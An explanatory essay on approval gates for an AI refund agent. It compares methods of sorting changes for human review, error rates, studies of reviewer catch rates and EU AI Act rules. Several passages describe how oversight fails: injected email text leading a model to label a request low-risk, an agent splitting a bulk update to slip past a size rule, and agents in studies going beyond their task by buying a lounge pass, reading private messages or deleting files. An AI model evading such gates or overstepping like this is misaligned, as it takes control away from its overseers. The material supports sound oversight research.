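A manager can judge a new refund ceiling before it takes effect only if the system holds it for her. An approval gate therefore depends on a sorter, a program or model that examines each proposed change and either holds it for approval or lets it through. Ten changes that the refund agent might propose in an ordinary month show how hard it is to sort them.

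The agent corrects an address, raises the limit on automatic refunds from $50 to $500, updates 5,000 prices, and installs a package that reads photographs of receipts. It adds a supplier to the list of firms it may not order replacements from. It saves a note that customers who mention a lawyer always get refunds. In the refund instruction, it changes "if the claim arrives within 30 days" to "if the customer claims within 30 days". It fixes a spelling mistake in a code comment, which the computer ignores. It restructures the payment code to make it easier to read without changing its results. It deletes the database column that records which courier delivered each order.

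The shop could sort these changes in six ways:

- File location: hold changes in the folders for code, settings and instructions, and pass changes in the database and the memory folder.
- Operation type: pass updates to single records and saved notes, and hold file edits, installations, deletions and any operation whose effect is unknown.
- The agent's own label: ask the agent whether the change alters how it decides, and hold the change if it answers yes.
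- Tracing: follow the altered item through the software, and hold the change if the item can reach a decision.
- Replay: decide the past 90 days of claims under the old and new versions, and hold the change if any outcome differs.
- Predicted risk: score each change by its resemblance to earlier changes that caused incidents, and hold those with high scores.

The table shows what each method would do under plausible assumptions about the shop. The second column gives the class under the definitions used so far.

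| Change | Class | File location | Operation type | Agent's label | Tracing | Replay | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct an address | Data | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Block a supplier | Disputed | Pass | Pass | Pass | Hold | Pass | Pass |
| Raise the refund limit | Disputed | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| Save a rule-like note | Disputed | Pass | Pass | Pass | Hold | Pass | Pass |
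| Reword an instruction | Logic | Hold | Hold | Pass | Hold | Hold | Pass |
| Fix a code comment | Neither | Hold | Hold | Pass | Pass | Pass | Hold |
| Restructure code, same results | Neither | Hold | Hold | Pass | Hold | Pass | Hold |
| Install a package | Logic | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold | Pass | Hold |
| Update 5,000 prices | Data | Pass | Hold | Pass | Hold | Pass | Hold |
| Drop a database column | Data | Pass | Hold | Pass | Hold | Hold | Hold |

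The six methods give the same result for only two of the ten changes, the address and the refund limit. Using the agent's own label sends two changes to the manager for approval, while tracing sends eight. The comment fix and the restructuring are neither data nor logic changes, because they alter code without altering any record or decision, but several methods would still send them to the manager.

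### Sorting by location or operation

Sorting changes by file location takes the least work. NanoClaw, Claude Code and Codex all use some form of it, and the operating system can enforce it regardless of what the agent tries to do. But the result depends on where the developers happened to store each item. If they moved the refund limit from the settings file to a database table, the agent could change it without approval, even though the effect on payments would be the same. The list of blocked suppliers is already in the database, so the agent can stop all orders from a firm without anyone's approval.

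One way to sort changes is by operation type, based on which tool the agent uses. Gumloop is a platform on which companies build agents. *Human in the loop*, part of its documentation, describes an optional mode called "Ask for writes/deletes", in which tools that only read run freely, while write, delete and unknown-risk operations need approval. Gumloop sorts each tool when a customer connects it, and the customer can reclassify any tool. By default, the agent may use every tool without asking.

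Gumloop's mode would hold all ten of the refund agent's changes for approval, because each one writes or deletes something. The mode separates reading from writing, which is easier than separating data from logic. The version in the table is more permissive because it lets updates to single records through. Like Gumloop's mode, it holds changes whose risk is unknown. These include the update to 5,000 prices, which the agent makes with a free-form database command whose effects the sorter cannot determine in advance.

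A sorter can also examine the details of an operation. Gumloop lets customers write conditions on a tool's inputs, for example to require approval only for emails to people outside the company. The shop could hold any price update that covers more than 100 products for approval. The agent can draft such conditions, but a person has to approve each one before it takes effect. That approval matters because a new condition changes the sorter.

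### Asking the agent or another model

Having the agent label its own changes is the only method that takes into account why each change was proposed, but even an honest agent can mislabel a change if it misunderstands the consequences. In the table, the agent labels the new wording of the refund instruction harmless because it meant only to tidy it. Under that wording, however, a customer who posts a claim on day 29 that arrives on day 32 now qualifies for a refund. The agent also mistakenly treats the courier column as unused, although the rule that allows one courier's parcels 31 days depends on it.

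An attacker could also influence the label. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns against relying on a language model that is exposed to the same untrusted content as the request it is judging. Hostile text there could lead the model to mark the request as low-risk. The refund agent faces this risk whenever it proposes a change after reading a customer's email. A separate model that sees only the proposed change is less vulnerable, but the change may contain text from the email.

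AWS therefore recommends deterministic rules, which always give the same answer for the same input, as the authoritative signal. A model's output may also be used if deterministic rules check it again. Text in an email cannot change the answer such rules give, but the rules can still be wrong, as the file-location rule is about the blocked supplier. One way to combine the two is to let a model hold a change that the rules would pass, but never release one that the rules hold.

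AWS also suggests combining the type of operation with signals about the request, such as its frequency, the time of day and recent anomalies. The shop could let an ordinary address correction through but hold the 300th one in an hour for approval.

### Tracing values and replaying cases

Tracing starts with the changed item and finds every line of the program that reads it. It then finds every value those lines compute, and continues until it reaches a decision or runs out of lines. For the refund limit, it soon reaches the test that compares a claim's amount with the limit. Tracing also shows that the software checks the blocked supplier list before each order and that a product's price determines the size of a refund.

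Tracing is the only method in the table that holds both the blocked supplier and the lawyer note, partly because it holds almost everything. Strict tracing would hold even a corrected delivery date, one of the plainest data changes in the shop, because the program compares it with the date of the claim. The address passes only because the software copies it onto parcels without comparing it with anything. A more useful tracer would count the decisions that use each value, which is one for a delivery date and thousands for the refund limit. That count would show how many decisions a change affects, but it wouldn't separate data from logic.

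Tracing also cannot reliably follow a value through a language model. It can show that a note enters the model's context but not how the model will use it, so to avoid missing a logic change, the system has to hold every note for human approval.

Replay avoids this problem by comparing outcomes. It detects the new meaning of the refund instruction if the sample includes a claim that was posted on time but arrived late. It also correctly passes the comment fix and the restructured code. However, it reveals only differences that affect cases in the sample. If the three customers who mentioned a lawyer had all claimed on time, the note would not change their refunds, so it would pass. The new package passes because nothing uses it yet, and the blocked supplier passes because the sample contains claims but no orders.

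Rare effects are easy to miss even in a large sample. At 100 claims a week, 90 days contain about 1,300 claims. If a change alters the outcome of one claim in 1,000, there is about a 27% chance (0.999^1,300) that none of the 1,300 outcomes will differ. A language model's decision on the same claim may also vary between runs, so the shop would have to run each version several times to separate the effect of the change from chance.

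### Rice's theorem

Better engineering can improve all these methods, but it cannot produce a perfect sorter for code. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that if a question is about what programs do, and the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, then no procedure can answer it correctly for every program. For example, no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever pay a late claim. The theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "refund", which a simple search can answer.

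The limit on sorting follows in four steps:

1. Take the shop's present refund program, and ask whether another program gives the same result for every possible claim. This is a question about what the other program does.
2. The answer is yes for some programs, such as a copy with a corrected comment, and no for others, such as a copy with a 60-day rule.
3. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can answer the question correctly for every program.
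4. A perfect sorter would have to answer it for any new version that the agent might propose, so a perfect sorter cannot exist.

Running a program tests it on only a limited number of inputs. Reading the code may require working out whether a calculation ever ends, and no method can do that for every calculation.

Despite the theorem, a sorter can be right about many changes. To check the comment fix, a program can translate both versions into instructions for the processor and compare them. If the instructions are identical, so are the results. The shop can also make its rules easier to check by restricting how people can write them. Suppose a refund rule can depend only on the number of days since delivery, from 0 to 365, and a whole-dollar amount from $1 to $500. A computer can compare the old and new rules on all 366 × 500 = 183,000 possible cases almost immediately.

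Some changes to unrestricted code will remain hard to classify as data or logic. If the shop holds them for approval, the manager will review some harmless restructuring, but if it lets them through, some changes in behaviour will take effect without her approval. A sorter can avoid either error completely, for example by holding everything, but not both. Gumloop's rule for unknown operations leads to extra reviews, whereas a sorter that relies on replay alone will miss some changes.

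### What a small error rate does

Suppose a larger company's agents make 1,000 changes a day, 50 to logic and 950 to data. Also suppose the sorter mistakenly lets 5% of the logic changes through without approval and holds 5% of the data changes for approval.

| Actual class | Held for approval | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Data | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| Total | 95 | 905 | 1,000 |

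On an average day, 2.5 logic changes take effect without approval, which is more than 900 a year. Reviewers receive 95 changes a day, half of which don't need approval. At the $8 assumed earlier for a simple review, reviewing that half costs $380 a day.

The sorter's misses also limit how many bad logic changes the gate can stop. If the sorter sends 95% of them to reviewers, and reviewers stop half of those they see, as in the earlier calculation, the gate stops 0.95 × 0.5, or 47.5%, of all bad logic changes. More careful review cannot catch the 5% that reviewers never see.

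The rarer logic changes are, the larger the share of needless reviews. If only five of the 1,000 changes are logic, the same sorter holds 4.75 logic changes and 49.75 data changes, so about nine in ten reviews are needless. The company could make the sorter more cautious. With 50 logic changes a day, a sorter that missed only 1% of them but wrongly held 20% of the data changes would let one logic change through every two days. Reviewers would have about 240 changes to read each day instead of 95.

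### Predicting which changes will cause trouble

Meta has instead tried to estimate how likely a code change is to cause harm, without first deciding what kind of change it is. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes models that score each code change by its chance of causing a severe incident, meaning a serious fault that affects users. Meta developed the scores for weekends, holidays and other periods when it restricts changes. Holding a random 10% of changes would catch about 10% of the incidents that changes cause, so a score is useful only if holding the 10% it rates riskiest catches more.

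The company's existing model was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a change and converts the total into a probability. Those facts included the number of files, the author's experience and whether a file had been involved in an earlier incident. The team compared it with language models given the title, the test plan and the code. They had trained the best one, which had 13 billion parameters, on Meta's past code changes and then on which of them had caused incidents. The test covered 181,052 later changes and 305 incidents, a rate of 0.17%.

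| Share of changes held | Incidents caught by regression | Incidents caught by the best language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

The language model ranks changes far better than chance, but it would be a weak gate by itself. Holding the riskiest 10% of changes would mean holding about 18,100 to catch 129 incidents, or roughly 140 per incident, and the other 176 incidents would still get through. Training on past incidents was essential, because the same model without it caught fewer incidents than the regression at every level.

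Abreu and colleagues also explain why the regression makes mistakes like the one with the code comment in the ten-change table. A change that only adds comments cannot cause an incident, but the regression may flag it because an earlier change to the same file caused one. A model that reads the code might recognise that the comment is harmless to the running program. However, an agent that later edits the code would read the comment and might rely on it.

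*Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) compares predicted risk with file location as ways to choose which code changes to hold. Meta had asked experts to list the parts of the code where they thought changes were most dangerous. In historical data, holding every change to those parts would have affected 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of severe incidents. A model that scored files would have caught 56% while holding the same number of changes, and a model that scored whole changes would have caught 60.8%.

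This is evidence against lists of files that people choose by judgement, but a change's location was still a strong signal. When Meta held no more than 20% of changes, scoring files worked at least as well as scoring whole changes, because a small fraction of files accounted for most incidents. The shop could therefore improve its list of protected files by checking which files had caused trouble before.

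Meta then used the change model during a winter holiday period. It held 16% of changes, and engineers released about a third of those after giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter, 42% more changes went through and severe incidents fell by 52%. Other differences between the two winters may explain part of this result. Mockus and colleagues also warn against treating the model's factors as causes. For example, changes with more reviewers had a higher predicted risk, probably because engineers already gave extra attention to code they distrusted.

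About 5% of code changes in a study at Amazon's video service led to incidents, which makes it a closer comparison with the 1,000 daily changes. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) tested a statistical model on 149 risky and 2,831 safe changes. The model used measurements of the changed code, such as its complexity and breaches of coding style. It found 78.8% of the risky changes, and 92.6% of the changes it flagged were risky. The team also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a few examples and asked it to judge the changes. Claude found almost as many of the risky changes, 77.9%, but only 15.7% of the changes it flagged were risky.

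If 50 of 1,000 changes were risky, each method would find about 39 of them at those rates and miss 11. The statistical model would flag about 43 changes, including three safe ones. The prompted language model would flag about 248, including 209 safe ones, so reviewers would have almost six times as many changes to check.

The statistical model may do worse in practice. Kurup and colleagues didn't separate their training and test data by date, so the model could learn from changes made after the ones it was judging. On a public set of open-source changes, its flags were right 68.9% of the time. They had not yet tried the model alongside real releases. They intend it to flag changes for people to review, not to block them automatically, and they accept extra flags in order to miss fewer risky changes.

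Meta has gone further by using predicted risk to remove human review from some code changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR. Most changes that automated tools write must pass fixed rules, then a risk score, and then a check by a language model that reads the code. A change must pass all three, so the model cannot release a change that the rules hold. The model's confidence that every part of the change is safe must be at least 8 out of 10. Its safe categories include comment updates and restructuring that leaves behaviour unchanged, but Rice's theorem means that it cannot always tell whether restructuring does so. Approved changes from automated tools take effect after a set delay, during which a person can still reject them.

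RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into use. Engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes one-third as often as other changes, and those changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. Lower rates are expected because RADAR selects changes that already look safe, and the comparison doesn't show how human reviewers would have done on the same changes. But it does show that a large company can let many logic changes through without human approval and record few incidents from them.

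These results mostly concern code. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) reports that configuration changes are another large cause of incidents, and that the separate models for them are less developed. The shop would need a record of which price updates, notes and settings caused harm before it could train a similar model on its agent's data changes.

A risk model is also trained only on recorded harm, so it can miss changes that never cause an incident but that the owner may object to, such as a higher refund limit. Predicted risk fits the cost formula for when review is worthwhile more closely than the split between data and logic does. It is less useful for decisions that the owner should make regardless of how likely they are to cause a fault.

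### Mixed and split changes

All six methods give each proposed item a single label, but an item can contain several changes. Suppose the update of 5,000 prices also contains a line that makes the checkout round every total up to the next dollar. A sorter that goes by the update's title or by most of its contents would label it data, and the new rounding rule would take effect without human approval.

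The safer approach is to treat the whole proposal like its riskiest part. In RADAR, a single sign of risk stops the language model from accepting any part of the change. Similarly, when a Gumloop agent wants to run a script, the approval card previews the code and lists any calls it makes to other tools, so the reviewer can see if a script full of calculations also sends an email.

Holding a whole proposal when any part is flagged makes large proposals more likely to wait needlessly. If a sorter wrongly flags 5% of harmless parts and its errors are independent, it will hold 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of harmless proposals with ten parts. Developers can reduce the delay by asking the agent to propose each part separately, which also makes the parts easier to read, but reviewers can then miss how large the overall change is.

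If the shop holds any update to more than 100 prices for approval, it will catch the 5,000 new prices when they arrive together. But if an agent works through the supplier's list one product at a time, the rule would miss the same changes because each would look like an ordinary correction. The agent could avoid the gate this way without intending to. Small changes can also interact, so labeling each one separately would not reveal a problem like the earlier double payments.

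Size limits don't solve this. In the study by Kurup and colleagues, the number of lines and files changed predicted risk much less well than the complexity of the code did. A limit can make each proposal short enough to read, but a short edit to the refund rule may matter more than a long one to the website's layout.

Standing permissions create the same difficulty because they apply one decision to many later changes. A Gumloop user can tick "Don't ask again for this tool" when approving a request, and the agent may then use that tool without asking. A manager who ticked it after one price correction would also be approving the next 4,999. AWS advises tying each standing permission to a specific command, form of input or resource. It warns that an unlimited permission for a type of operation effectively removes human oversight from all operations of that type.

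Daily limits restrict how many changes an agent can make before someone notices a problem, but they don't limit the combined effect of those changes. RADAR allows each set of instructions for its code-writing agent between 10 and 2,000 changes a day, depending on that set's record. It also requires 60 days without a production incident before that agent's changes can skip human review.

To find that effect, the shop has to compare the present agent with the last version that a person approved, instead of with the version just before it. Suppose the sorter passes any change that alters the outcome of less than 1% of claims. After 50 such changes, almost half the claims could have a different outcome, although no single change was large enough to be held for approval. A weekly replay against the approved version would show the combined difference. For this, the shop would have to save everything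 that steered the approved agent, including its notes, lists and limits as well as its code.

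## Do human approvers catch bad changes?

Comparing an agent with its last approved version helps only if the approval was sound. If the manager misses a fault in a refund rule and approves it, later versions will match it and the comparison won't reveal the fault. The earlier cost calculation assumed that she stops half of the bad changes she sees. In experiments from 2026, the catch rate ranged from about 5% to 60%, depending on what people had to judge and how many requests they had already answered.

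### Dangerous commands in routine prompts

The largest of these experiments comes from Anthropic. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked the user by default before running most commands. Anthropic then changed the default for individual and team subscribers, so that a classifier, a language model that sorts actions into safe and risky, decides instead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change.

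Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

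Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person check each command after the classifier would have stopped six more, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. People refused about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so commands that got past the classifier were also more likely to get past people.

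The testers also did worse as they handled more requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start.

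In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

The planted commands are better evidence of how carefully people review than the 97% approval rate, because the researchers knew those commands should be refused. A high approval rate is consistent with careful review. If 2% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer will still approve 98% of all requests.

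### What the study means for the refund rule

With a catch rate of 13.6%, the expected saving from reviewing a refund rule falls from $100 to about $27 (0.136 × 0.02 × $10,000), less than half the review's $60 cost. To break even, the manager would have to catch 30% of bad rules. At a 13.6% catch rate, the review would cover its cost only if at least 4.4% of proposed rules were wrong, instead of the 2% assumed so far.

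This calculation may be too pessimistic, because it combines a hurried reviewer's catch rate with a careful reviewer's cost. If the manager only glances at the request, the review might cost $2, and even a 13.6% catch rate would justify it. But if the shop is paying for a careful review, most of that money is wasted when the manager only glances.

Anthropic's figure may not apply directly to the manager. The company published the study to support a default setting in its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a bad command. Their expertise is also unclear. They are called professional testers in Anthropic's text but developers in a chart caption quoted by Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement.

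The study also tested commands rather than changes to decision rules. Recognizing a dangerous command takes knowledge of computers, while judging a refund period takes knowledge of the shop, which the manager has. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a 60-day refund period looks reasonable. The manager's catch rate could therefore be higher or lower than the testers'.

Anthropic's data from real sessions shows the same pattern as the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and because a model graded the harm.

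The classifier also does worse on some tests than on others. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account from Anthropic, reports that it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

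Willison is convinced that the classifier is safer than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the planted commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the classifier also stops attacks hidden in text the agent reads. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that serve real users), but its experiment did not measure how well people review such changes.

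### Why people reject more plans than commands

Claude Code sometimes presents a plan and asks the user to approve it. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people pay more attention to some requests than to others, which may favour requiring approval rarely and for only a few kinds of change.

A plan usually covers a whole piece of work, whereas a command is one small step in it. To judge a plan, users need to know what they want, which they know better than anyone else. A proposed refund rule is more like a plan than a command, because it describes how the agent will behave and the manager knows how she wants it to. If the shop asks her only about such rules, she might examine them as closely as users seem to examine plans.

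But the share of plans that users reject doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch. Suppose ten of 100 plans are bad. The 39 rejections could include all ten, or only about four if users rejected plans at random. Users may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or have changed their minds, and plans may need correction more often than commands do. To find out whether people catch bad plans more often than bad commands, Anthropic would have to plant some bad plans, as it did with the commands.

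### An experiment without a vendor

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an independently funded experiment in which 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and banking tasks. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, read private messages and permanently delete an old timesheet.

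Yan compared three ways of controlling the assistant. One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and asked about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Method of control | Average requests per person | Excessive actions blocked |
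|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model passes some actions, person decides the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Person's standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

At a catch rate of 59.6%, reviewing the refund rule would cost $60 and save about $119, so the gate would be worthwhile. The participants may have done better than those in Anthropic's study because there were only 18 requests, and each described the action in plain language, including any amount or recipient. They could also compare each action with the tasks they had been given.

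The result still varied greatly with the action. In the group that decided everything, 7 of 34 people let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but 30 of 34 let it call the airport to confirm a flight. Some may have considered the call helpful, though nobody had asked for it. The participants weren't risking their own money or data, and they spent about eight seconds on each decision. They also denied about 6% of the necessary actions, so the shop's reviewer will probably reject some good changes too.

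The standing rules are the closest parallel to a gate on logic changes, because they specify in advance which kinds of action need a person's approval. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked about actions that went too far, participants approved 133 of 199. In 24 of 56 cases where participants had said beforehand that the assistant should never take a particular action, they approved it when asked.

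A rule that sends logic changes to a manager is also an "ask" rule. It guarantees that she gets a request but doesn't determine how she responds. If the shop knows it will never accept a refund period above 45 days, it can have the software refuse such proposals outright.

### Reviewing code

Changes to an agent's logic are often written as code, which gives a reviewer more to examine than a single command. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study from the National University of Singapore and MIT, tested how well people notice faults in code. In the study, 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some faults made an automatic check fail, and others passed every check.

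Participants readily noticed the faults that made a check fail but often missed the silent ones, even though many felt highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the fault. Others saw evidence of it but misread it. The 60-day refund rule would be a silent fault, because the file loads and every payment goes through.

People who review code carefully may be less careful with other requests. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who did not. The data are self-reported and the sample was not representative, but the results suggest that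 a manager who studies every line of a refund rule might still approve a new software package based on its name, as NanoClaw's approval card encourages her to do.

Agents can also produce more code than people have time to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling each engineer's completed pull requests (also called merge requests). By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting about 44 a month, up from 21. The total number of pull requests had roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle.

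| Share of all pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automatic review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment. Most of the extra reviews were therefore approvals that left no sign of how closely anyone had looked. Reviewers may still have read these changes carefully, so the figures don't prove that they stopped paying attention.

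The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, although He and colleagues point out that reversals miss many defects and problems that make code harder to maintain. The result could mean that the automatic reviewers made up for the missing human ones, that the human reviews had caught little, or that the faults have yet to appear. Data from one company with generous AI budgets can't show which explanation is right.

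Public code shows a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined pull requests that agents had written for popular open-source projects. Among those with a recorded review, almost 59% were reviewed only by agents and about 10% only by people, though some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in AI projects, people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a typical gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis adjusted for how much each contributor submitted, so it may depend more on who submits the changes than on how reviewers treat AI.

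Reviewers may also focus on the wrong faults. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), a study of security changes written by AI, found that reviewers often accepted code with well-known weaknesses while rejecting other changes for minor problems. In the shop, a manager could reject a refund rule over its wording and then approve a reworded version with the same 60-day limit.

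Surveys by DORA, a software delivery research programme now part of Google, also cast doubt on approval by people outside the team. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018), a book based on these surveys, reports that teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board released changes more slowly, but their changes failed about as often as other teams'. This is a correlation, and companies with riskier systems may be more likely to require outside approval. Still, it is a reason not to choose approvers by rank. The shop's operations manager is a sensible approver for refund rules because she knows the policy, but she may add little by approving a change to the payment code.

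### What improves review

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study suggests that asking less often would reduce approval fatigue. In Yan's experiment, however, people who received 10 requests blocked no more excessive actions than those who received 18, perhaps because neither group had answered enough requests to get tired. Cutting a reviewer's load from 100 requests to 10 may therefore help much more than cutting it from 18 to 10.

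The timing of requests also matters, at least for speed. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people. Asking them for confirmation at points during a long task, instead of only at the end, reduced completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of them preferred it. Fewer requests about refund rules will not help much if the same manager also has to approve large payments, software packages and emails all day, because she has to divide her attention among them all.

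In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they decide on agents' requests. They recommend that systems not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the person may just be tired. If the manager approves ten price corrections in a row, the agent should not conclude that she no longer wants to see them.

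Another improvement is to show the reviewer what a change will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had allowed all actions without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

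However, more explanation doesn't necessarily help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research with 12 people each. In one, a participant ordering pizza read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the cart, and believed it, although the browser showed only two. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

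The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly improved. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. When participants missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than without the display.

The results from Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the gate should show the manager a visible failure instead of a better explanation. The gate already tries each new rule on sample claims, so it could show any surprising results beside the diff, such as "claim on day 45: refused under the present rule, $80 under the new one". This evidence is indirect, because neither experiment compared a diff alone with the same diff plus its predicted effects.

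*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight needs, and suggests having a second person review consequential actions. If two reviewers each caught 13.6% of bad rules and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch about 25%, which is less than the 30% that one reviewer would have to catch to justify the cost. If each caught half, the second reviewer would save another $50 per rule but cost another $60. The shop would do better to reserve a second reviewer for changes that could cost far more than a wrong refund rule.

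The shop can measure the manager's catch rate with planted faults, as Hope's operator could for the panel of model reviewers. It might propose a rule that drops the delivery date from the refund check and see whether the manager rejects it. The gate must block every planted change, even if she approves it. Afterwards, the shop can show her what she missed. Anthropic's study can't show whether such feedback makes people more careful, because each tester saw only one planted command.

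A small shop would learn little from a few of these tests. If the manager caught 8 of 20 planted changes, or 40%, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 64%, so the shop couldn't tell whether it was above the 30% needed to break even. The shop would need about 100 planted changes to be reasonably sure that a measured 40% was really above 30%. By then she might see more planted changes than real ones and become unusually suspicious, which would raise her measured rate above her rate in ordinary work. A company that runs approval gates for many shops could spread the tests across all their managers, but it would learn only their average catch rate.

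## How do laws and regulators decide which changes need approval?

A shop can choose which of its agent's changes a manager must approve, but a bank or a maker of medical software has less choice because regulators decide which changes need new approval. Regulators rarely base this decision only on whether a change affects data or logic. Some agree on limits in advance and allow any change within them, while others measure the effect a change would have.

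The medical and banking rules described here do not govern a shop's refund agent, and the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems almost certainly don't either. Applying them to the agent is only an illustration of which changes each approach would hold for approval.

### Planned and unplanned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. For most stand-alone systems, the provider does the assessment itself, so the approval often comes from inside the company.

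Under the EU AI Act, a later change to a system requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. The website Sysart advises companies to check every model update and prompt change against the definition, so changing a few words in a prompt may require the same check as new code.

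Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after its release, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider fixed them in advance and covered them in the first assessment. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and retrains it every month. If the company specified from the start which records the software would learn from and how far its results could move, each monthly version can go into use without a new assessment, even though the software's logic has changed.

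If refunds were a high-risk use, extending the refund period from 30 days to 60 might not need a new assessment. The agent would keep the same purpose, and the longer period might not affect its accuracy, records or oversight. The extra $500 a day would matter to the shop, but the Act's requirements mainly protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. By contrast, if the shop started using the agent's notes to decide which customers may buy on credit, the system would have a new purpose even if nobody had changed its code.

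Article 14 covers human oversight while a system is in use. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The article doesn't require a person to approve each change to the system. Its closest equivalent to an approval gate is a rule that at least two people must generally confirm a match from software that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, before anyone acts on it.

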